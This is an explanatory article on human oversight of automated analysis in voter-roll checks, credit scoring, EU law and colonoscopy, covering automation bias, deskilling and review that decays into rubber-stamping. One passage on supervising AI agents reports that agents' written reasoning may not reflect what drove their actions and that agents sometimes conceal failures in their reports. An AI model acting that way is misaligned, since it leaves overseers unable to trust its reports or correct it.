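# Human oversight of AI analysis in high-stakes fields, and the resistance to full automation

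## What a human judgement step is and the ways it can fail

Human oversight of AI means having a person supervise an automated system, usually with the authority to change what the system does. It matters most in fields where a wrong result can do serious harm, such as voter registration, vote counting, medicine and nuclear safety. Institutions in these fields use software to go through more data than their staff could read, but most still require a *human judgement step*, a point at which a person, the *reviewer*, must assess the software's output before it takes effect. Some laws also require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

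In November 2025 Brianna Lennon, the clerk who runs elections in Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 registered voters whom SAVE, a federal citizenship-checking tool, had flagged as possible noncitizens. The Texas Tribune, which investigated the tool with ProPublica, reported that the second person on the list had registered at his naturalization ceremony with help from one of Lennon's staff, whose initials were on the form. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens. A clerk in Lennon's position must decide whether to act on each flag, and a mistake may take the vote from a citizen or leave an ineligible person on the roll.

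### From a finding to a decision

Analysis and decision are easily confused in this case. *Analysis* produces a finding, here that government records do not show a certain voter to be a citizen. *Decision* is the choice to suspend the voter, cancel the registration or leave it alone. The software did only the analysis. Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division responsible for the tool, told the reporters that it was up to the states to decide whom to keep on their rolls.

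A finding is harder to distinguish from a decision once a rule attaches a fixed consequence to it. Hanna (2026), in *Critics fear a midterm purge*, reported that a new Ohio law requires a county's election board to strike a voter from the roll "promptly" once the secretary of state names that voter as a noncitizen. A board employee still carries out the cancellation, but the finding has in effect become the decision. The same problem has arisen in European law on consumer credit. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point to the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

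Institutions can give a person different roles in a decision. With a *human in the loop*, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under *full automation*, the system acts and nobody assesses its individual outputs. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They tell the two apart by asking whether the process would stop without the person, as it would with a human in the loop, or still produce decisions. On an older scale of automation levels, they place the dividing line between a computer that carries out its suggestion if a person approves and one that gives the person a limited time to veto.

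Voter rolls offer approximate examples of people in the loop and on the loop. North Carolina will require county boards to hold a hearing before they cancel a challenged registration, which puts people in the loop. Missouri's first instruction to its counties was closer to putting people on the loop. It told officials to immediately suspend flagged voters' ability to vote while the state checked the findings. In January 2026, the state told them to restore the voters the tool had flagged in error. A weekly audit of a system's logs can improve later outputs, but it cannot help a voter whom a polling place has already turned away.

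A person can also be in the loop without judging anything. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes Anthony Nel, a Texan who became a citizen as a teenager. Denton County mailed Nel one notice asking for proof of citizenship and cancelled the registration when 30 days passed without it, as the state's election code instructs. County staff carried out both steps, but the missed deadline triggered the cancellation, and no official concluded that Nel was a noncitizen. A human judgement step is a *rubber stamp* when the person approves outputs without examining them. Baum and Laux argue that a reviewer who merely clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

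### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell a working judgement step from a rubber stamp. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows of that action, can carry it out and wants to. The paper turns this into four conditions, and calls oversight effective if and only if the reviewer meets all of them.

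*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which nobody considers the reviewer's objections. An Ohio board employee who doubts a flag but must cancel anyway lacks causal power. In St. Louis, by contrast, the election board followed its attorney's advice and did not change the eligibility of anyone on its list. Lacking a real choice may also affect how reviewers see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one.

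*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about a situation to tell when and how to intervene. In late October 2025, Celia Israel, the voter registrar of Travis County, Texas, began asking for records from the state's driver's licence agency, which collects proof of citizenship from people who register to vote there. In December the county learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already given the agency that proof. Until then, Israel could hold back the notices to voters but could not tell which of the 97 had been flagged by mistake.

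A reviewer has *self-control* if they can decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. In an election office, overload is the more likely problem. Texas announced its flagged voters while early voting was under way, and a clerk who opens the files at the end of a long polling day may miss the one line that matters, despite having both the authority and the records.

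The remaining condition, *fitting intentions*, concerns what the reviewer is trying to achieve. A clerk who wants to shrink the roll for partisan reasons fails it, and so does one who only wants to finish the list before the deadline. Job incentives can also make a conscientious clerk fail it. Sterz and colleagues expect that if reviewers had to write a report after every *override* (a decision to reject or change the system's output), some would let doubtful outputs stand because they felt they could not justify the change.

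These conditions come from conceptual argument, informed by psychology, law and philosophy. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given setting requires. The list is therefore useful for finding the fault in an arrangement, but not much use for predicting how many errors a reviewer will find. Sterz and colleagues also use three of the conditions together, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, as their test of moral responsibility. By that test, a clerk who had neither the records nor the power to refuse is not morally responsible for a wrongful cancellation, even if the clerk signed it.

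### Trusting the system too much or too little

Reviewers with adequate records and authority can still misjudge how far to rely on the system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers first documented this bias in settings such as aviation and have since found it in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnosis. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks and related scenarios, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that the bias causes.

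A *commission error* happens when someone acts on a wrong output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A clerk would commit one by cancelling the registration of the man from the naturalization ceremony even though the initialled form was in the file. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In Denton County, 14 of the 84 people the software flagged had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The software was right about those 14, but if it had missed them, a clerk who opens only the flagged files would have missed them too.

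Automation bias overlaps with *complacency*, a lapse of attention in which the reviewer checks less because the system has worked well for a long time. A complacent clerk does not open the file, while a clerk with automation bias may open it, see the initials and cancel anyway, assuming the federal database must be right. The boundary is not sharp, since researchers also use the term automation bias when a person relies on the output instead of looking further.

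*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error: rejecting an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake, even if they have watched the algorithm outperform the human. Distrust alone does not amount to aversion. Lennon refused to remove voters solely because the tool had flagged them, which was a sound response to the evidence because more than half of the flags were wrong. It would have been aversion if the list had been more reliable than the county's own checks and Lennon had rejected it over one conspicuous mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, notes that automation bias now gets more emphasis because AI errors tend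 to look plausible, but that aversion can be equally harmful.

Measuring a reviewer's performance therefore takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the *false-override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose 40 of a system's 100 flags are wrong, and a clerk reverses 30 of the wrong ones and 6 of the 60 correct ones. The catch rate is 75 per cent and the false-override rate is 10 per cent. A clerk who reversed every flag would score 100 per cent on both, and one who approved every flag would score zero on both.

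### Bainbridge's argument

A reviewer's ability also changes over time, because automation takes away the work through which people learn to judge the output. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It discusses the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

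Taking over from an automated system is harder than controlling the process manually was. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they should be more skilled than average, yet they have had less practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and set the process oscillating. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement for using knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators might also come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't prepare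 this way.

Watching is no easier, since studies cited by Bainbridge showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that operators must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. They cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

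*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's own ability at a task that a system now usually performs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in which unused skills decayed faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones, which is a concern for people whose job is to check documents and analyses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never acquire the underlying skill.

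Part of this account fits the voter rolls well. Texas ran more than 18 million registrations through the federal tool and got back 2,724 names, about 0.015 per cent. The names that reach a county office include awkward cases like Nel's, in which a child became a citizen through the parents and federal records may not show it. Other parts fit less well, because a clerk has days to decide, while a plant operator may have only seconds. Lennon also didn't need to analyse the same data better than the database did, because the county held a document that the database lacked. Bainbridge's impossible task arises when the reviewer has the same information as the machine and less capacity to process it. Independent evidence makes the task much easier, and fields differ widely in how much of it their reviewers have.

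### Where the positions part

People disagree about how institutions should use human review. Some hold that a person must decide whenever an output could do serious harm, because a person can weigh circumstances outside the data and be held accountable for the result. Others argue that human review tends to become a formality, which gives the machine's mistakes a person's authority without correcting them. Advocates of full automation hold that the machine should decide alone wherever it is more accurate, because a less accurate reviewer is likely to introduce more errors than they correct.

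These camps disagree about facts as well as values. The most basic factual question is whether reviewers catch enough errors to justify the correct outputs they wrongly override. Another is whether adding a reviewer improves the results, which depends on what the comparison is. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. A pair can achieve augmentation and still do worse than the AI alone, so for an advocate of full automation, only synergy would justify keeping the reviewer on grounds of accuracy. The camps also disagree about whether better design would change the answer, for instance by having reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the AI's output.

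## The case for keeping a person as the decider

There are several arguments for having a person decide, and they require different things of that person. Some depend on the person correcting the system's mistakes, so evidence about how often reviewers catch errors could refute them. Others rest on what an institution owes the people it judges, and would hold even if the system were more accurate than the person. European law draws on both kinds of argument.

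### Arguments about getting the answer right

A reviewer may know something that the system does not. In Boone County, that evidence was a form with a staff member's initials on it, and in a bank it might be an employment contract that the applicant signed last week. The argument from private information depends on such evidence existing in a useful share of cases, and on the reviewer recognising it and weighing it correctly. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override helps when the output is more likely wrong than right, given everything the reviewer has seen, including the output itself. This can be true even if the reviewer is not the better judge overall.

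An institution can weaken this argument by giving the system the missing records. If Texas had checked the flagged names against files at the driver's licence agency before sending out its lists, clerks in Travis County might have received fewer mistaken flags. The reviewer would then add only unrecorded information, such as a voter's explanation at the counter. An institution can also test the argument against a log of past overrides. If the overrides were wrong at least as often as they were right, the reviewers' extra information would not be helping.

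Statistical systems also struggle with people who resemble nobody in their data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice described how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people by assigning them to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did. Someone with savings but no credit history in the country may have no comparable group, yet the software may still return a number that looks like any other. The argument from unusual cases holds only if such cases occur, the system does not reliably flag them, and a person will notice them and can reason about them from general knowledge. For example, a clerk who knows that children can become citizens through their parents might think to ask Anthony Nel about his.

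The argument that a person should decide because people can reason about unusual cases assumes that they will notice those cases. An unusual case can produce an ordinary score, and a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell that the case is unusual. Researchers could test the assumption by planting unusual cases among routine ones. If reviewers missed most of them, the argument would fail in that setting, however well people reason about the cases they notice. Systems that reliably referred unfamiliar cases to staff would also narrow the argument, since people would then need to decide only those cases.

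The argument from correlated error concerns how mistakes are spread across cases. Suppose 100 counties each face one awkward case of the same kind, and each decision has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of mistakes is five, whoever decides. If 100 clerks err independently, the chance of more than 15 mistakes is below one in 10,000. If all the counties follow one system, which handles that kind of case either correctly or wrongly, there is a 95 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 5 per cent chance of 100. For *n* decisions with error probability *p* and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the number of mistakes is

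*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) ρ].

The standard deviation, or typical distance from the expected five mistakes, is 2.2 with independent clerks and 21.8 with a single shared system. An appeals office can cope with a few scattered mistakes a year, but a hundred in the week before an election may overwhelm it. Disagreement between offices also signals that something is wrong, and that warning is lost when every office runs the same program.

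The clerks in this example are no more accurate than the machine, so the argument depends more on the independence of their errors than on their skill. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises the standard deviation to 7.2, more than triple the figure for independent errors. Shared training or a common instruction from the state could produce that much correlation, and automation bias does produce it, because clerks who all follow the system share its mistakes. Evidence that different reviewers tend to get the same cases wrong would weaken the argument. So would cheap, independently built systems that made different errors. A shared fault also has an advantage, because a single repair fixes it everywhere once somebody finds it.

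### Arguments that survive a more accurate machine

The argument from responsibility applies even if software makes fewer mistakes than any official. Its premise is that an institution that seriously harms someone, for example when they lose a loan, a job or a vote, owes that person reasons about their own case and someone answerable for those reasons. Software can print an explanation, but nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. The engineers and managers behind it made general choices covering thousands of cases and never considered this person's case. Proponents conclude that a person has to decide it.

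For this argument, the reviewer must be competent but need not be more accurate than the machine. By Sterz and colleagues' test, a clerk who lacks the records or the power to refuse is not a morally responsible person for the decision, and critics charge that the clerk's signature only shifts blame.

The premise about engineers and managers is the most doubtful, because a court can hold a company or an agency liable without finding an individual who decided the case. The practical case for an individual decider would be much weaker if people harmed by automated decisions got explanations and compensation from organisations as readily as others get them from named officials. The moral claim that a person should be judged by another person would remain, and data cannot settle it.

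A related demand is contestability. To contest a decision, people need to know the grounds for it and put their own evidence to someone who can change it. They need this even when a machine is right 99 times in 100, because the affected person may be the hundredth case and is often best placed to show it. Ji's *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the judgement can still understand, question and reshape it. A reviewer could diligently check every file without making that possible.

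This argument requires only a person who can hear an objection, so a machine could still make every initial decision. It also depends on people being able to use the procedure. Nel, a citizen, lost the registration simply by missing a deadline. If records showed that hardly anyone with a good objection raised it, or that the officials who heard objections almost never changed a wrong result, that would be a reason not to rely on contestability as a safeguard, though people could still have a claim to be heard.

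Waiting before an irreversible act is worthwhile if new information might change the decision and the delay would do little harm. A county can restore a registration that it wrongly cancelled in March, but it cannot give back a vote that someone was unable to cast in November. Had Travis County cancelled its flagged registrations at once, it would have acted before learning that some of those voters had already given proof of citizenship. Ji adds that a probability or a score can make an uncertain future appear more settled than it is, which may make waiting seem pointless when it isn't.

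Waiting is less useful when the machine is more accurate, but it still has some benefit as long as the machine makes mistakes. However, this argument supports only a delay, which a timer can impose. The institution needs a person only if someone must look for new information or judge it when it arrives. If records showed that delays almost never changed a decision, there would be little reason to delay. The argument also fails where waiting itself does irreversible harm, as it may when a patient's condition is getting worse.

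One compromise is to let the system take a reversible step immediately and reserve the final step for a person. Missouri's instruction to suspend flagged voters while the state checked the findings roughly followed this approach. But a suspension still in force on election day keeps someone from voting just as a cancellation would, and lifting it later can't restore the missed vote.

### Human bias and inconsistency

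Reviewers have prejudices, get tired and decide similar cases differently, so an opponent can reasonably ask why an institution should put them in charge of software that applies the same rule to everyone. Part of the answer is that supporters of human review usually propose a person who works with the machine's output, not one who works alone. Whether that combination is fairer depends on which outputs the reviewer changes. A clerk who overrides flags on familiar surnames and lets the others stand adds bias to whatever the system already had. An institution can check for this by comparing catch rates and false-override rates across groups of voters. A large gap would seriously weaken the arguments for human review that rest on accuracy.

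Inconsistent human decisions are unfair in themselves, because two applicants with identical files should get the same answer. Inconsistency also keeps human errors scattered, which is an advantage under the argument from correlated error, but only if someone finds and corrects them. Otherwise, the errors amount to arbitrary treatment. A bias that most reviewers share is worse, because it repeats across cases as a software fault does and can be harder to detect. An auditor can test a program for bias by running the same file twice with only the surname changed, but a clerk given both versions may recognise the file.

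The objection is weaker against the arguments from responsibility and contestability. People need a right to contest decisions partly because officials are fallible, and a tribunal can make a biased official explain a decision and can then reverse it. But an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones. If studies found that reviewers usually followed the AI's output and came up with their reasons afterwards, it would be hard to argue that a human decider gives people the reasons they deserve.

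### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a website that automatically refuses an application for credit. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so organisations can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

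Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions under which an organisation may let a machine decide. The automated decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that the safeguards in an authorising law must include the same rights. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not list.

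Unless an exception applies, a person must take part before the decision takes effect. Under an exception, the machine may decide, and a person reviews the decision only if the affected individual asks. Review on request lets people contest decisions, but it makes poor use of a reviewer's ability to spot unusual cases or draw on information the machine lacks, because nobody looks at a mistaken refusal until the applicant complains.

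EU institutions are now negotiating changes to this rule. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package aimed at simplifying the EU's digital rulebook (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April compromise text from the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, kept the prohibition. According to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), a recital would clarify that a company could use the exception for contracts even if a person could also have made the decision. This would considerably weaken the case for human review of contracts, because a company would not have to show that its staff were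 unable to make the decision.

The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should have its own in February, after which the institutions can begin negotiating. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new text.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A company can easily avoid a rule about decisions if it can describe its product as mere analysis. This was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. The applicant, OQ, was unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide access to the data it held and to delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers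 made the decisions. A German court then asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and the automated scoring met the condition about processing. For the condition about effects, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

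The judgment also considers a narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal counts as the decision. SCHUFA would then escape Article 22 and would not have to tell applicants about the logic behind their scores. The bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information to fulfil it. The argument from responsibility is directed at this situation, where the bank makes a decision it cannot explain and SCHUFA, which knows the reasons, says it did not decide.

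Under the ruling, the score remains subject to Article 22 even if a bank employee later approves the refusal. However, not every score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders weighed among many factors and often disregarded would probably fall outside the reasoning. Applying the ruling therefore requires finding out how often recipients follow an output. Even a very high rate does not show that their staff failed to examine the output, since a careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate system. The CJEU avoided this difficulty by considering how the score affected the applicant instead of what the bank's staff had thought about.

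### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts which decisions organisations may leave to a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how developers design high-risk systems for human oversight. Because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, it depends more than Article 22 does on reviewers catching errors.

Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These provisions correspond fairly closely to the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require. None of them requires a person to approve each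 output, so an arrangement with a human on the loop can also comply.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a statute. The design must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This requirement is modest, because reviewers can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it, and the article does not set a share of errors that they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional methods of compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement of this kind.

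The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If they err independently, both will confirm only 1 per cent of them, but if one follows the other, the figure stays at 10 per cent. The preamble allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator, so the law does not guarantee independent errors. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

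Developers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which blames delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
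| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | Providers and deployers of older systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

A company that starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged could remain exempt from Article 14 of the EU AI Act indefinitely. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for older systems.

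### Rules outside the EU

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in automated decisions. South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page. The act has special rules for "high-impact" AI, systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples.

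A company that operates such a system must have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It must also provide a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and keep records of the steps it took to make the system safe and trustworthy. A Korean applicant in OQ's position would therefore have grounds to demand the criteria behind a score without first having to show that the score was a decision.

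Enforcement will be slow to follow. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the government planned a grace period of several years for all administrative fines. In its own documents, the responsible ministry compared the intended effect to a regulatory moratorium.

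## The case that human review turns into a formality

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly cannot judge the output of the automated systems they oversee, although laws on human oversight assume they can. He adds that ineffective oversight does harm by helping agencies justify using faulty systems and leaving front-line staff to answer for the results.

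Green collected 41 documents, from statutes to software vendors' manuals, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

A restriction on solely automated decisions can encourage agencies to add a reviewer in name only, because that is an easy way to comply. Freedom to depart from the algorithm helps only if people use it well. Police officers using live facial recognition in London believed the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants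 with the same score. In experiments cited by Green, explanations of the algorithm's output sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, although policymakers hope that such explanations will make human involvement more meaningful.

The judges complicate the charge that review becomes a formality, because they often override the outputs they review. Green claims that people are bad at telling which outputs to change, whether they change many or few. The remedy depends on the kind of mistake, since more time per case might help an officer who accepts every match but would do little about a judge's bias.

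### How a check decays

A reviewer may start out examining every case and end up approving nearly all of them unread. Lack of time is the simplest cause. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality. If *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* the time that one proper review takes and *C* the reviewing time available, staff can review everything properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

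In a hypothetical benefits office, two reviewers each spend six hours a day checking claims that software has flagged as fraudulent. If the software flags 240 claims a day, their combined 720 minutes allow three minutes for each. A proper check, which means opening the file, comparing it with other records and writing a note, takes 12 minutes. The reviewers could check 60 claims properly and confirm the other 180 flags without opening the files. If 5 per cent of the flags are wrong, the software makes 12 mistakes a day, and the reviewers would find about three of them, or 25 per cent, even if they never missed one in a file they opened.

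Hiring helps, but growth in the caseload can use up the gain. By Naito's formula, if the caseload grows by 30 per cent a year, an office that can only just keep up gains 2.6 years by doubling its staff. The formula is a theoretical model, aimed at fields such as patent examination where anyone can submit more work. It matters less where the caseload is small, as in Travis County, which had 97 flagged voters. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

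Reviewers can become complacent even when they have enough time. If the benefits software improved until only one flag in 500 was wrong, a reviewer handling 120 claims a day would meet a mistake about once every four working days, and every other check would confirm the software's finding. Following the system can then be rational. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analysed a control-room fault in which the automatic alerts were much more reliable than the operator. An operator who wanted to minimise expected costs should always have followed the alerts, and would then have contributed nothing to the outcome.

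A hurried reviewer also tends to rely on whatever is on the screen, which may be the system's own account of its work. Brianna Lennon could check the federal tool's flags against forms in the county's files, but someone supervising an AI agent, software that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, may have no comparable records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, lists what such a person would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its changes of plan and the messages between its components. Agents produce this material faster than people can read it. The written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. Yet in one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan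 as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Reviewers may also consult colleagues less, which would deprive them of another source of independent information. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, suggests that a precise score or convincing text can make professionals feel certain and so less likely to ask for advice. This is a plausible conjecture rather than a measured effect.

Disagreeing with the system usually takes more effort than agreeing. A reviewer can approve with one click, while some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that experts who overrule an AI and make a mistake have to defend that decision, so they may find it safer to agree. Fear of blame can also encourage overrides.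 A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may expect to be blamed if that person commits another crime, which could help explain why judges' overrides so often favour detention.

Agents make the problem worse by asking for permission so often that users stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "approval fatigue". Like Bainbridge, they argue that the damage lasts, because people who hand over the work lose the skill they need to supervise it.

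One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a complicated plan. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the paper's evidence for a lasting decline comes from early studies and users' own reports.

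### The colonoscopy study

The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it.

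The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before each centre introduced the AI with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after that, when doctors were getting used to the software. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

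Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower. The rate fell at all four centres, but the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

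Other explanations are possible, and workload is the most serious. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments for people on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whose reaction Science Media Centre España also published, noted that busier or more tired doctors might find less. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Such a record would have helped to distinguish haste from lost skill.

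Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the unaided rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. But the figures would be the same if something else, such as the heavier workload, had lowered detection in all examinations.

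A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. The trial does not directly contradict the Polish study, in which researchers measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they still used AI on other days. Doctors might become less watchful while they have the software and recover once it is gone.

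The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* found a "reassuring signal" in another study, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues caution that this study ran for three years, long enough that ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the evidence for deskilling a "signal" that still needs testing. Budzyń and colleagues have described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

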